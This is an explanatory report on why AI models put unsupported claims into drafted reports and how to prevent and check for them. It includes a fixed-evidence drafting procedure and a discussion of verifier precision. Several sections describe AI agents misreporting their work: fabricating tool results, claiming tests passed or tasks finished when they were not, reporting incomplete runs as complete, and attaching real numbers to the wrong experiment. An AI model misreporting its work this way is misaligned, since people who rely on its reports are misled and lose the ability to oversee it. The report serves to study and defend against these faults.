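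### The form of the document

An incident report normally has headings for cause, impact and recommendations. A model given those headings and E1 to E4 has to write something under each heading, but the record contains nothing about the cause.

Kalai and Vempala describe an extreme case, a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". There are no such elves, so no true completion exists, and the model is unlikely to write that it has no idea because its training text rarely contains retractions of that kind. A more ordinary prompt, such as the heading "Root cause:", creates a similar problem when the record contains no cause. The problem is probably milder there because real incident reports sometimes say that the cause is under investigation, and a model can learn to write that too.

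The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, and the most relevant experiment comes from journalism. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok. They asked each tool five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific, and one of the researchers checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence. Twelve answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers.

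(The paper gives the counts as 4 of 10 for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT was the tool with ten answers, so the two are almost certainly swapped. The 40% holds either way.)

The most specific question was a request for a point-by-point account of particular court cases, with references to testimony and data. ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated in every answer to it, however many documents they had. They may have made up details to supply each item requested, but the question may also have been harder, and there were only five such answers.

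Most of the errors Hagar and colleagues found were descriptions of sources that the documents did not support, such as saying that an article was "written for a general audience". Literature overviews normally characterise their sources, so a drafter would be expected to supply such descriptions. Few of the errors were invented names or numbers, although several answers contained fabricated quotations. The tools also dropped attributions, turning a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. This is an overstatement, since the document does support the claim that the senator said it.

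The effect of headings would be easy to test by giving a model the same record with and without a "Root cause" heading and counting the causes it invents each time.

### Stored knowledge mixing with the evidence

A model draws on what it learned in training as well as on the record it is given. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces part of the mechanism that determines whether a model answers from that knowledge or declines to answer. The study looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

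In one language model, researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default when someone asks a question. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this default, so the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, the model declines to answer because the default stays on. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model said he played chess.

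This switch can also go wrong without interference. When the researchers asked for the title of a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper by other people. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model lacked the fact it needed.

The organisations in KPMG's report were mostly well known too. A model trained on many texts about UBS and Microsoft might produce a confident sentence about the bank's AI agents for the same reason the model in the experiment named the wrong paper. This is speculation, partly because KPMG has not said how it produced the text. The experiment also used short questions with no documents attached, so it does not show what the same features do when the prompt includes documents.

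Other work shows that models draw on stored knowledge even when they are given documents. Wallat and colleagues' finding on unfaithful citations is one example, and the model that corrected Google's founding date, contradicting its source, is another. In the pump report, a model could easily have learned that worn bearings are a common cause of pump failure, but that general fact is not evidence about pump 2.

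A model needs its stored knowledge to understand the record, so removing that knowledge would not solve the problem. The model must know something about pumps to recognize that "restarted" in E2 implies an earlier stop and that the calls about low pressure may be related to that stop. The same knowledge also leads it to add the bearing, which the record does not mention.

### Agents that report work they did not do

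When an agent finishes a task, its last message is a short report on its work, and the evidence for that report is the log of what it did. The agent may report that the tests passed when the log contains no test run. In such cases, the model has the log and still makes a claim that the log does not support, or even contradicts.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier Claude models often made up tool calls and their results, as if a database or command line had responded. Mythos Preview instead said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

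OpenAI tests for two faults of this kind. One test uses coding tasks designed to elicit false reports about the model's actions, its checks or the tools it had. The other sets a task that needs a web search when the search tool is unavailable, and the model fails if it doesn't say so. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of Anthropic's June card, gives figures for dishonest summaries of code. A blog post, *GPT-5.5 hallucination rate*, relays a result from the safety lab Apollo Research, which gave models an impossible programming task.

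| False report | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest summary of code | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% |
| Claim to have finished an impossible task | GPT-5.4: 7% | GPT-5.5: 29% |
| Misleading account of coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol: 4 times Astra's rate | GPT-6 Astra |
| Silence about the missing search tool | GPT-5.6 Sol: 10 times Astra's rate | GPT-6 Astra |

The rates apply only to the tests that produced them. OpenAI picked its coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions meant to prevent it, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use. The models in the first row also differ in size, since Sonnet is a smaller and cheaper line than Fable.

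An agent may falsely report completed work because of the same incentive that leads models to guess. If a grader reads only the last message, "all tests pass" scores higher than "I could not run the tests". OpenAI treats this kind of deception as a plausible sign of a more general tendency to put finishing the task first. An agent that writes a paper about its experiments can also misattribute a real number to the wrong run, and catching that error requires a different check.

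A false statement that a report was checked can do more harm than a false detail, because a person who commissioned the report and believes the statement may not check the rest. A statement such as "I compared every figure with the evidence record" is a factual claim and needs support like any other.

### Whether stronger models do it less

On most tests, newer models make fewer unsupported claims. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. The conversations were chosen for being hard, so OpenAI warns against reading the scores as everyday error rates. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or to claim falsely that it has finished a task. It also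 describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6.

Of these measures, "hallucinated inputs" is the closest to the pump report, because the model behaves as if it had been given something it was not. In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, where higher scores appear to be better, Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on prompts with missing context, up from a previous best of 80.8%, and 84.8% on prompts that assume an ability the model lacks, up from 61.8%.

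These are the developers' own tests, and outsiders can't always tell what a score means. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who say the Astra card does not always properly explain its evaluations.

Progress has also been uneven. Apollo's result for GPT-5.5 was about four times worse than for GPT-5.4. Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, in that it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false when it judges the harm to be low. An instruction in a drafting template to "state the root cause" could have a similar effect if the record doesn't contain one.

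Results are less encouraging when models summarise supplied text, at least for the models of early 2026. The company Vectara measures how often models add details that the source document does not support. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* reports rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for the much larger GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also reports that models hallucinate two to three times as often in reasoning modes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) had reported the opposite, that GPT-5 hallucinates less, especially when reasoning.

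Both could be right. Reasoning helps a model recall a fact or count letters, but in a summary it may also produce inferences that go beyond the document. Newer models also tended to do worse in the overgeneralised summaries of scientific papers described earlier. So better answers to questions from memory are weak evidence that a model has improved at drafting from a record.

The faults that remain in the strongest models are also harder to see. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When teams, some of them experts, used the model for biological research, the card reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature of only shallow relevance or overestimating how new a small variation is. An automatic search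 for fake titles would miss these faults, as it would miss PwC's irrelevant sources.

A long report is likely to contain unsupported claims even when the error rate is low. Suppose each claim has an independent 4% chance of being unsupported. A report of 200 claims then contains eight unsupported ones on average, and its chance of containing none is about 1 in 3,500. At a 1% rate, it still contains two on average and has about a 13% chance of containing none. In practice the errors are not independent. In Hagar and colleagues' test, twelve answers had about three hallucinations each and the other 28 had none. More reports will therefore be free of unsupported claims than this calculation suggests, but the rest will contain more of them.

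## Drafting from a fixed evidence record

Someone who commissions a report can't change a model's training, but can control what the model reads and what form its answer takes. One way to do this is to draft from a fixed evidence record, in five steps:

1. Freeze the evidence and number it.
2. Decide which facts the report may state and what each item can establish.
3. Have the model select passages before it writes.
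4. Have it attach an identifier to each claim as it writes.
5. Require "not established by the record" wherever the evidence runs out.

For the pump stoppage, the result might read:

> Pump 2 stopped at 02:14 (E1). It restarted at about 03:00, according to an operator's note (E2). The company took 37 calls about low pressure between 02:30 and 04:00 (E4). The record does not establish the cause of the stop or the number of homes affected.

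A manager may like this draft less than the one that mentions the worn bearing, but can now see what somebody still has to find out. Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, but nobody seems to have tested all five together.

### Freezing and numbering

Freezing the record means nobody adds, removes or edits an item during drafting and checking. Otherwise the drafter and the checker may work from different evidence. If the fitter's report arrives a week later, it becomes E5 in a new version of the record, and someone rechecks the claims it affects.

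In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) fixed the evidence record for a test of reports on the contents of phones. They recorded the evidence's SHA-256 value, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and kept the finished packages read-only. Software extracted 51,849 output files from one public phone archive. The team held back outputs with unresolved faults, such as tables the software had mixed together, and ended up with 2,192 records, each with its own identifier.

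The size of a numbered item also affects how easily a reader can check a claim. If E4 is a single item containing all 37 calls, a reader checking a claim about one caller has to search the whole list. Numbering the calls from E4.1 to E4.37 takes a few minutes and lets the reader go straight to the right one.

### Deciding what each item can establish

Even when the record is frozen, someone who knows the subject should decide what a drafter may conclude from it before the model starts, because a model may treat any row of data as material for a finding. Das and colleagues made 702 such decisions for the public phone, 650 about data fields and 52 about timestamps. They separated values that could support a finding from values that only help to trace a record or describe its format. They point out that a file or a timestamp does not by itself establish who used the phone or what that person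 intended.

In the pump record, E1 can establish a time and E4 a number of calls, but E3 is harder to use. It fully supports the claim "The last service was on 11 January", but putting that claim under the heading "Cause" implies that the contractor was to blame. The list of permitted facts should therefore also specify where each fact may appear.

The next choice is whether to give the model the whole record or only a list of permitted facts. Das and colleagues gave their models all 2,192 records. They withheld a list of 27 facts that a report should contain and used it only for scoring. With the whole record, a model can find things the reviewers overlooked, but it has far more material to overinterpret. A list of permitted facts removes most of that material, but a person has to do much of the work of the report to make the list. For four items, making the list takes almost no effort,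 so the water company should probably use one.

### Selecting passages before writing

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, worked out the best-known version of the third step. The model first copies out, word for word, the passages it intends to use. A program looks for each passage in the sources and discards any it can't find. The model then sorts the passages into ordered groups, with one group for each sentence it plans to write. Finally it writes the sentences one at a time. If C<sub>i+1</sub> is the next group of passages and s<sub>1:i</sub> are the sentences so far, the model looks for the sentence s<sub>i+1</sub> that maximises

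p(s<sub>i+1</sub> | s<sub>1:i</sub>, C<sub>i+1</sub>)

The passages in each group then serve as the citation for the sentence written from that group. In the pump record, E1, E2 and E4 would each supply a group. No passage gives a cause, so there is no group from which to write a sentence about it. A reviewer can also read the selected passages before the sentences are written, without being swayed by fluent prose.

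Slobodkin and colleagues compared a version of this method, in which the model planned and wrote in a single call, with ALCE, a method in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Both methods used the same Gemini model. Human raters judged whether each sentence was fully supported by its citation and recorded how long the check took.

| Task | Method | Sentences with full support | Time to check |
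|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Cite whole documents while writing | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answering questions | Select passages first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Summarising several documents | Cite whole documents while writing | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summarising several documents | Select passages first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |

Checking was much faster in both tasks, but the summaries were less well supported. Part of this drop comes from comparing short excerpts with whole documents, which are more likely to contain the support somewhere. Of the 109 sentences that raters marked as not fully supported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the chosen passage or in an adjacent one. The model could still see the text around its chosen passages and seems to have used details from it. Showing the model only the passages would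 presumably make this less common, but passages are easier to misread out of context.

The test used a Gemini model that is now old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current drafts. The time saved should change less with newer models, because it depends on how much text a person has to read. A drawback of the method is that it needs several model calls, while ordinary drafting needs one.

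### Citing while writing or afterwards

A serious alternative to the fourth step is to let the model write freely and then run a second pass that looks for evidence for each sentence. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this approach with citing while writing and recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes work. On the ALCE question set, their most advanced method of citing afterwards produced 75% of the expected citations, against 37% for the most advanced method of citing while writing. Two expert annotators checked sample responses from all the methods and found every claim properly backed in 78% of those cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing.

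Citing while writing did better on FEVER, a collection of short factual claims for verification. It scored 94% for correctness there, against 75% for citing afterwards, but produced only 27% of the expected citations, against 74%. (These figures are hard to reconcile. The paper defines correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score of 94% requires recall of at least 89%, and its definition of recall is almost the same as its definition of coverage.)

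The recommendation does not transfer well to a fixed record. Saxena and colleagues mostly used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and much of their test measured whether a system could find the right sources. The water company can find all four of its sources. Its problem is the sentence that has no source, and a second pass starts with that sentence already written and searches for a source to cite. Such a search could easily have matched PwC's 13 million charging points to a chart of electric cars. Saxena and colleagues also did not test selecting passages first.

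Even so, a citation that a model attaches as it writes can support much less than the whole claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They instructed each model to follow every clinical claim with the identifier of a guideline section and a short exact quotation from that section. A program then checked whether the quotation was in the section, and a language model judged whether it supported the whole claim.

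| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | After a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Except for three small models, all the models quoted real text easily, but many of their quotations supported only part of the claim. For instance, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The passage it quoted gives the dose and the purpose but does not mention 12 weeks.

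Zhang and colleagues had a model search the sections the drafter had read for the missing support, and the last column shows the results. The search found support for 316 more of Opus 5's 658 claims. So Opus 5 usually had the evidence but quoted too little of it, which is a much smaller fault than inventing a bearing. However, a reader who has only the quotation can't tell which fault occurred.

Some of the other failures were overstatements. The main fault in 40 of Opus 5's claims was a recommendation stronger than the one in the quotation. In nine it was a wider group of patients, and in five it was an association presented as a cause.

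The results are fairly reliable as a measure of quoting. The judging model agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). However, both annotators were co-authors of the paper, and the judge was one of the 14 models. The questions were also easier than real ones, because the guidelines contained an answer to each.

Drafters can close some of the gap by writing shorter sentences, since Zhang and colleagues found that longer claims were fully supported less often. Length explained only part of the gap, because both larger Claude models scored below GPT-5.4 on short, medium and long claims. A prompt that told the models to support every point of a sentence helped most of them. General demands for accuracy tend to work less well, and some backfire. The prompt may have worked better because it specified what the model had to do.

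The two approaches work well together. A model can cite as it writes, and a second pass can then search for evidence for any claims the quotations don't cover, provided that it can return "no support found". This check needs a verifier, a program or model that judges whether evidence supports a claim.

### When the record has no answer

A template can let the drafter describe missing facts in free prose, or it can give each fact a field that accepts only a value with an identifier or the phrase "not established by the record". No study seems to have compared the two directly. The main argument for fields is that a program can reject any entry that has neither an identifier nor the fixed phrase. In free prose, readers can easily miss that no cause was established, and a phrase such as "consistent with wear" can hide the gap.

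A heading such as "Root cause" may lead a model to invent one, so the template must allow "not established" as an answer and the reviewer must not mark it down. The model can also make the opposite mistake and enter "not established" for something the record does contain. Das and colleagues guarded against this by counting how many of the authorised facts each report included.

Cautious wording can still make an unsupported claim. "The cause is under investigation" claims that someone is investigating, and nothing in E1 to E4 shows that. "The cause is unknown" also goes too far, because the operator may know it. "Not established by the record" means only that the record lacks the answer. Unlike most claims, this one can't be supported by any single item, so checking it means reading the whole record, which takes a minute with four items and much longer with 2,192.

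Developers also publish rules on how their models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version of its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the Spec's five values is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An August revision had clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. If the record contains no cause, an instruction to "state the root cause" has an unsupported premise, and a model following the Spec should presumably say so.

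Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's Model Spec is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Both documents describe intended behaviour, which matters more to someone writing a template than this difference. OpenAI calls the Spec a target as well as a description, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A company that wants the phrase "not established by the record" in its reports should therefore write it into the template and check for it.

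### The Android forensic study

The study by Das and colleagues comes closest to testing the whole procedure. It included freezing and numbering the evidence, human decisions about what was reportable, and citations, but the models did not have to select passages before drafting. Three models each wrote one report on each of two phones. The prompt required them to use only the supplied evidence, give references, avoid unsupported interpretation, and state limitations where the evidence was insufficient.

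Three doctoral researchers, who also co-wrote the paper, then split the six reports into 612 claims and labelled each one. Their categories were nearly the same as the four verdicts, plus "excluded" for text with no factual content. The first labelling and an independent recheck agreed on 494 claims. The researchers settled the other 118 by going back to the evidence, and did not look at the competing labels or the reasons for them until they had recorded a decision.

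| Report | Claims | Supported | Unsupported | Contradicted or overstated | Excluded | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public phone, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 203 | 156 | 43 | 4 | 0 | 168 of 189 |
| Public phone, Llama 3.1 8B | 142 | 85 | 56 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 135 |
| Public phone, Qwen3 235B | 202 | 175 | 26 | 1 | 0 | 145 of 189 |
| LG phone, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 20 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 0 | None required |
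| LG phone, Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 17 | None required |
| LG phone, Qwen3 235B | 25 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 0 | None required |
| Total | 612 | 424 | 163 | 8 | 17 | 313 of 513 |

All three reports on the public phone contained all 27 authorised facts. An editor who checked only for missing facts would have passed all three reports, although between 13% and 39% of their claims were unsupported.

Llama's report had no valid citations, yet 85 of its claims were supported. Das and colleagues note that an invalid citation may give the wrong identifier for a real item or refer to an item that isn't in the evidence. Their counts combine the two, so a single formatting mistake repeated 135 times could explain why Llama had no valid citations. A program that looked up each identifier in the record would catch most errors of either kind.

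The LG phone was a deliberate test of whether the models would report findings that the evidence couldn't support. The reviewers had accepted 65 rows of evidence but decided that none of them could support a finding, so a correct report would have said only that. The models wrote 65 claims, which matches the number of rows only by coincidence. Of these, 38 were unsupported, one was contradicted and one was overstated. Eight were supported, presumably because a statement about the limits of the evidence can be correct even when there are no findings to report. The other 17, all from Llama, had no factual content.

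Das and colleagues plan to release their prompts once a venue accepts the paper. Until then, it is unclear whether the prompt stated that nothing on this phone was reportable or left the models to work that out from the rows. If the prompt stated it, the models did not act on it. If they had to work it out, they never received the decision that the second step is meant to supply, and the result is a reason to give models that decision in writing.

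Each model wrote only one report per phone, so the study can't show how much a model's reports on the same phone would vary. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.1 8B are small or cheap models, and none of the three models was among the strongest available when they wrote the reports in July 2026. The authors labelled the claims themselves, and their two rounds of labelling disagreed on 19% of the claims, so the totals are less exact than they look. The LG phone was a stress test and does not represent ordinary casework.

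For a company deciding whether to adopt the procedure, the study's most serious gap is that no model wrote a report without the controls. Nobody can therefore say how many unsupported claims the controls prevented, although the study shows that they did not prevent all of them.

### The newsroom study

The TikTok test by Hagar and colleagues compares tools that handle evidence differently. It used 300 documents, made up of 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. NotebookLM, the tool that attaches citations, hallucinated about a third as often as ChatGPT and Gemini. Hagar and colleagues conclude that newsrooms should prefer tools that enforce attribution. If a tool has no built-in citations, they conclude that newsrooms should require a marker for the source passage behind every claim.

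That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. NotebookLM had two bad answers out of 15, against ten out of 25 for the other two tools together. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The tools also differed in how they handled the documents. Gemini read all of them in its prompt, around 923,000 tokens for the full set, while ChatGPT and NotebookLM retrieved parts. Retrieval alone can't explain NotebookLM's better result, because ChatGPT used it too. One person labelled all the answers, and the versions tested date from July and August 2025.

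The kinds of error are more useful than the error rates for judging the procedure. A program could have found the fabricated quotations by searching the documents for the exact words, but that search would have missed the unsupported interpretation that made up most of the errors. For example, ChatGPT presented a possible TikTok ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited. Hagar and colleagues classed that error among the five worst, which made up about 14% of the total.

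A company can deal with dropped attributions when it decides what each item of evidence can establish. A hearing transcript establishes that a senator called TikTok dangerous, so the permitted fact is "Senator [name] said that TikTok is dangerous". If the list of permitted facts contains only "TikTok is dangerous", the model may cite the right page of the transcript and still overstate what it shows.

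## Checking each claim against its source

A citation beside every claim gives a checker a place to start. The checker then has to isolate the claim from the rest of its sentence, find the relevant items in the record, judge whether they support the whole claim, and confirm that they concern the same event, quantity or experiment. One person can do this for the pump report in a few minutes. For a report with hundreds of claims, most organisations will want software to do part of the work, and software makes different mistakes at each stage.

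### Splitting the text into claims

The checker first splits each sentence into claims, and this step can introduce errors. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets three requirements for it. Each claim must follow from the original text (entailment). Together, the claims must include all the verifiable information in the text and nothing unverifiable (coverage). Each claim must keep its original meaning when read alone (decontextualization).

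Someone who carelessly splits "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" into claims to check might write "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes". That claim is true and easy to confirm, so nobody checks the numbers of stars and stripes.

Context lost when a sentence is split into claims is harder to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulation. If the split leaves only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find that Smith opposes regulating AI, and the checker will mark a correct sentence as false. A split can also cause the opposite mistake, which looks like a successful check. If a sentence calls a man named Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, the split may keep only "Miller has been described as an architect". A search then finds a John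 Miller who designs buildings, and the checker returns "supported" with a citation to the wrong man.

To measure such faults, Metropolitansky and Larson restored the missing context to each extracted claim, then searched the web for evidence on both the extracted and the fuller version. For 7.0% to 9.8% of claims, depending on the splitting method and the search engine, they found support for both versions, but the evidence for the extracted version did not support the fuller one. A tally of verdicts would count these claims as correct.

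Their own splitter, Claimify, puts inferred context in square brackets so that readers can see which words came from the original sentence. It also sets aside sentences that it can't interpret with confidence. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" may mean that each company did both or that each did one. Claimify set aside at most 5.4% of sentences in their tests. In a report, such a sentence should go back to the drafter, because readers will also have trouble interpreting it.

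Splitting a claim into smaller ones has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California could eventually yield "California exists". A sensible point to stop is when one piece of evidence, or a short combination of pieces, could settle the claim.

The list of claims has to include any causal link as a separate claim. A splitter might turn "Pump 2 failed at 02:14 because of a worn bearing" into "Pump 2 failed at 02:14" and "Pump 2 had a worn bearing". If a fitter later finds a worn bearing, both claims may pass, even though nobody has checked whether the bearing caused the failure.

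### Finding evidence and judging support

The checker can read everything in a record of four items, but when there are thousands, a search program picks a few passages and the verifier sees only those. A wrong verdict may then result from a poor search. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, ran one verifier with four search set-ups, each of which supplied five passages per claim. The best set-up, which searched only the relevant section of the right guideline, exposed 47 of the 59 distinct errors found by at least one set-up. The others exposed 42 or 43. A company can narrow its searches in a similar way by recording which items in the record belong to which incident.

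Wang and colleagues use "candidate" only for a link between a claim and material that may have contributed to it, when nobody has established that the material supports the claim. A checking program should store its search results under a similar label until someone has judged whether they support the claim.

Checking a claim can start with a quick test of whether the quoted evidence appears in the source. *VERGE* (2026), a system that looks for symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer in clinical notes, runs this test first, and then a language model judges whether the quoted words support the claim. The system checks negative findings separately, because a lack of quoted evidence for a symptom does not prove that the patient doesn't have it. For the same reason, "no homes lost supply" would be unsupported in the pump report, even though none of the four items records a home without water.

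The verifier must judge the whole claim. Many of the guideline quotations that Zhang and colleagues tested supported only part of a claim, a fault type they call "unsupported addition". "Pump 2 stopped at 02:14 because of a worn bearing (E1)" has this fault, and a verifier that accepts partial support would pass it.

A claim can also misstate how certain its source is. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) includes instructions for a verifier that compares claims with a doctor's summary and labels them supported, contradicted or not addressed. A claim counts as contradicted if it asserts what the doctor only raised as a possibility, or if it hedges what the doctor stated outright. The first error would be "overstated" under the four verdicts. The second is easy to overlook because hedging looks careful. For example, "pump 2 may have stopped at 02:14" casts doubt on something that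 E1 establishes.

The same instructions forbid the verifier from using outside clinical knowledge to judge whether a claim is plausible. If the summary doesn't mention a claim, the verifier labels it "not addressed", even if it is plausible.

### Precision and recall

A verifier meant to flag unsupported claims can miss some of them or flag supported ones. Its **recall** is the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Its **precision** is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported.

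Suppose a report contains 200 claims, of which 20 are unsupported. The verifier catches 86% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 27% of the others. These rates are close to the ones that Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured against errors that people had marked by hand. In whole claims, the result is roughly this:

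| | Verifier flags | Verifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Supported claims | 49 | 131 | 180 |
| Total | 66 | 134 | 200 |

Rounded to whole claims, recall is 17 out of 20, or 85%. Precision is 17 out of 66, or about 26%, so roughly three in four flags are false alarms. An editor who deleted every flagged claim would remove 49 supported claims along with the 17 unsupported ones.

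The verifier is still useful to an editor who treats a flag as a reason to check the claim. The editor reads 66 claims instead of 200 and finds 17 of the 20 unsupported ones. Among the claims that passed, only about 2% are unsupported, down from 10% in the whole draft. But the remaining three are not flagged, and the manager may act on one of them. An important claim, such as a cause, a casualty figure or an accusation, therefore needs a human check even when the verifier passes it.

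Precision also depends on how bad the draft was to begin with. If π is the share of claims that are unsupported, r the recall and f the share of good claims that the verifier wrongly flags, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With r = 0.86 and f = 0.27, the same verifier has a precision of about 68% when 40% of the claims are unsupported, 26% when 10% are, and 6% when 2% are. As drafters improve, a larger share of its flags will be false alarms, and a precision figure from a test set full of errors will overstate how precise it is on drafts with fewer errors. In the cardiology test, between 44.7% and 50.6% of the flags were real errors, but a buyer wouldn't necessarily see the same share on a cleaner draft.

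Some researchers instead count a pass as the positive result. In the 200-claim report, 131 of the 134 passed claims are supported, so precision is 98%. The verifier passes 131 of the 180 supported claims, so recall is 73%. Both these figures and the earlier pair describe the same verifier on the same draft. A program that passed every claim without reading it would have a precision of 90%, so high precision means little unless the reader also knows how many of the claims were supported.

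### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Numbers aren't always easier to verify than prose, even though a program can search for them. Papers by AI research agents show why, and they are unusually good test material because the agents' own files are available for comparison.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents by having them write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed each follow-up and said what it had to achieve. The rules, given to the agents in advance, required every number in a paper to trace to a log entry. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Of those 114, 90 had a mismatch between the paper and the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed.

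The agents also checked their own work too leniently in 58 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues inspected. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then checked for completeness against that program's list and reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. It should have checked against the original plan. A report has the same weakness if the drafter makes the list of claims to check.

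*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used the released files to find out what was wrong with the numbers, labelling 256 of them from 18 of the submissions. A number was "traceable" if a result file gave that value for the quantity the submission described, and "wrong source" if the value occurred only for something else, such as another experiment, metric or run.

| Label | Numbers |
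|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 |
| Wrong source | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a claim about a result | 45 |
| Total | 256 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but described something else. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate this share at 81% after correcting for the sample, which deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had certified. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but in the files it was the standard deviation of a different run. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its own method. A third reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only matching figure in the files was the time one step took, 1.57 seconds.

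These results don't rule out fabrication. An agent may have quoted a "not found" value from the literature or computed it without saving it, and an invented number could match an unrelated entry by chance, as the 1.57 may have done. But misattribution is a larger problem than fabrication in this sample.

When the researchers checked numbers by searching the files for each value, 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers passed. Result files can hold thousands of values, so a short number is likely to turn up somewhere. The researchers confirmed this by changing the last digits of reported numbers so that each was certainly wrong, and the search still found 88% of them. The same problem occurs even in a small record. A search for "02:14" would appear to confirm "customers began calling at 02:14", because E1 lists that as the time the pump stopped.

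#### The context-and-decoy checker

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether a matching value belongs to the right result. It uses no language model. For each number in a paper, it collects the surrounding words, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It then searches the machine-written result files for entries that round to the same value. It ignores the agent's prose and code, since neither shows that an experiment produced the number.

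Each matching entry gets a score for the words it shares with the claim. If C is the set of content words around the claim and E the set in the entry's label and file path, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

If a claim has eight content words, an entry has four, and they share three, their match score is 3/√(9 × 8), or about 0.35. The best match must score at least 0.12.

The checker then repeats the scoring with up to ten decoys, nearby values on either side of the real one. For 0.8749, the decoys range from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The real value must outscore every decoy. If a decoy scores as high, the files hold so many similar results that the match may be a coincidence.

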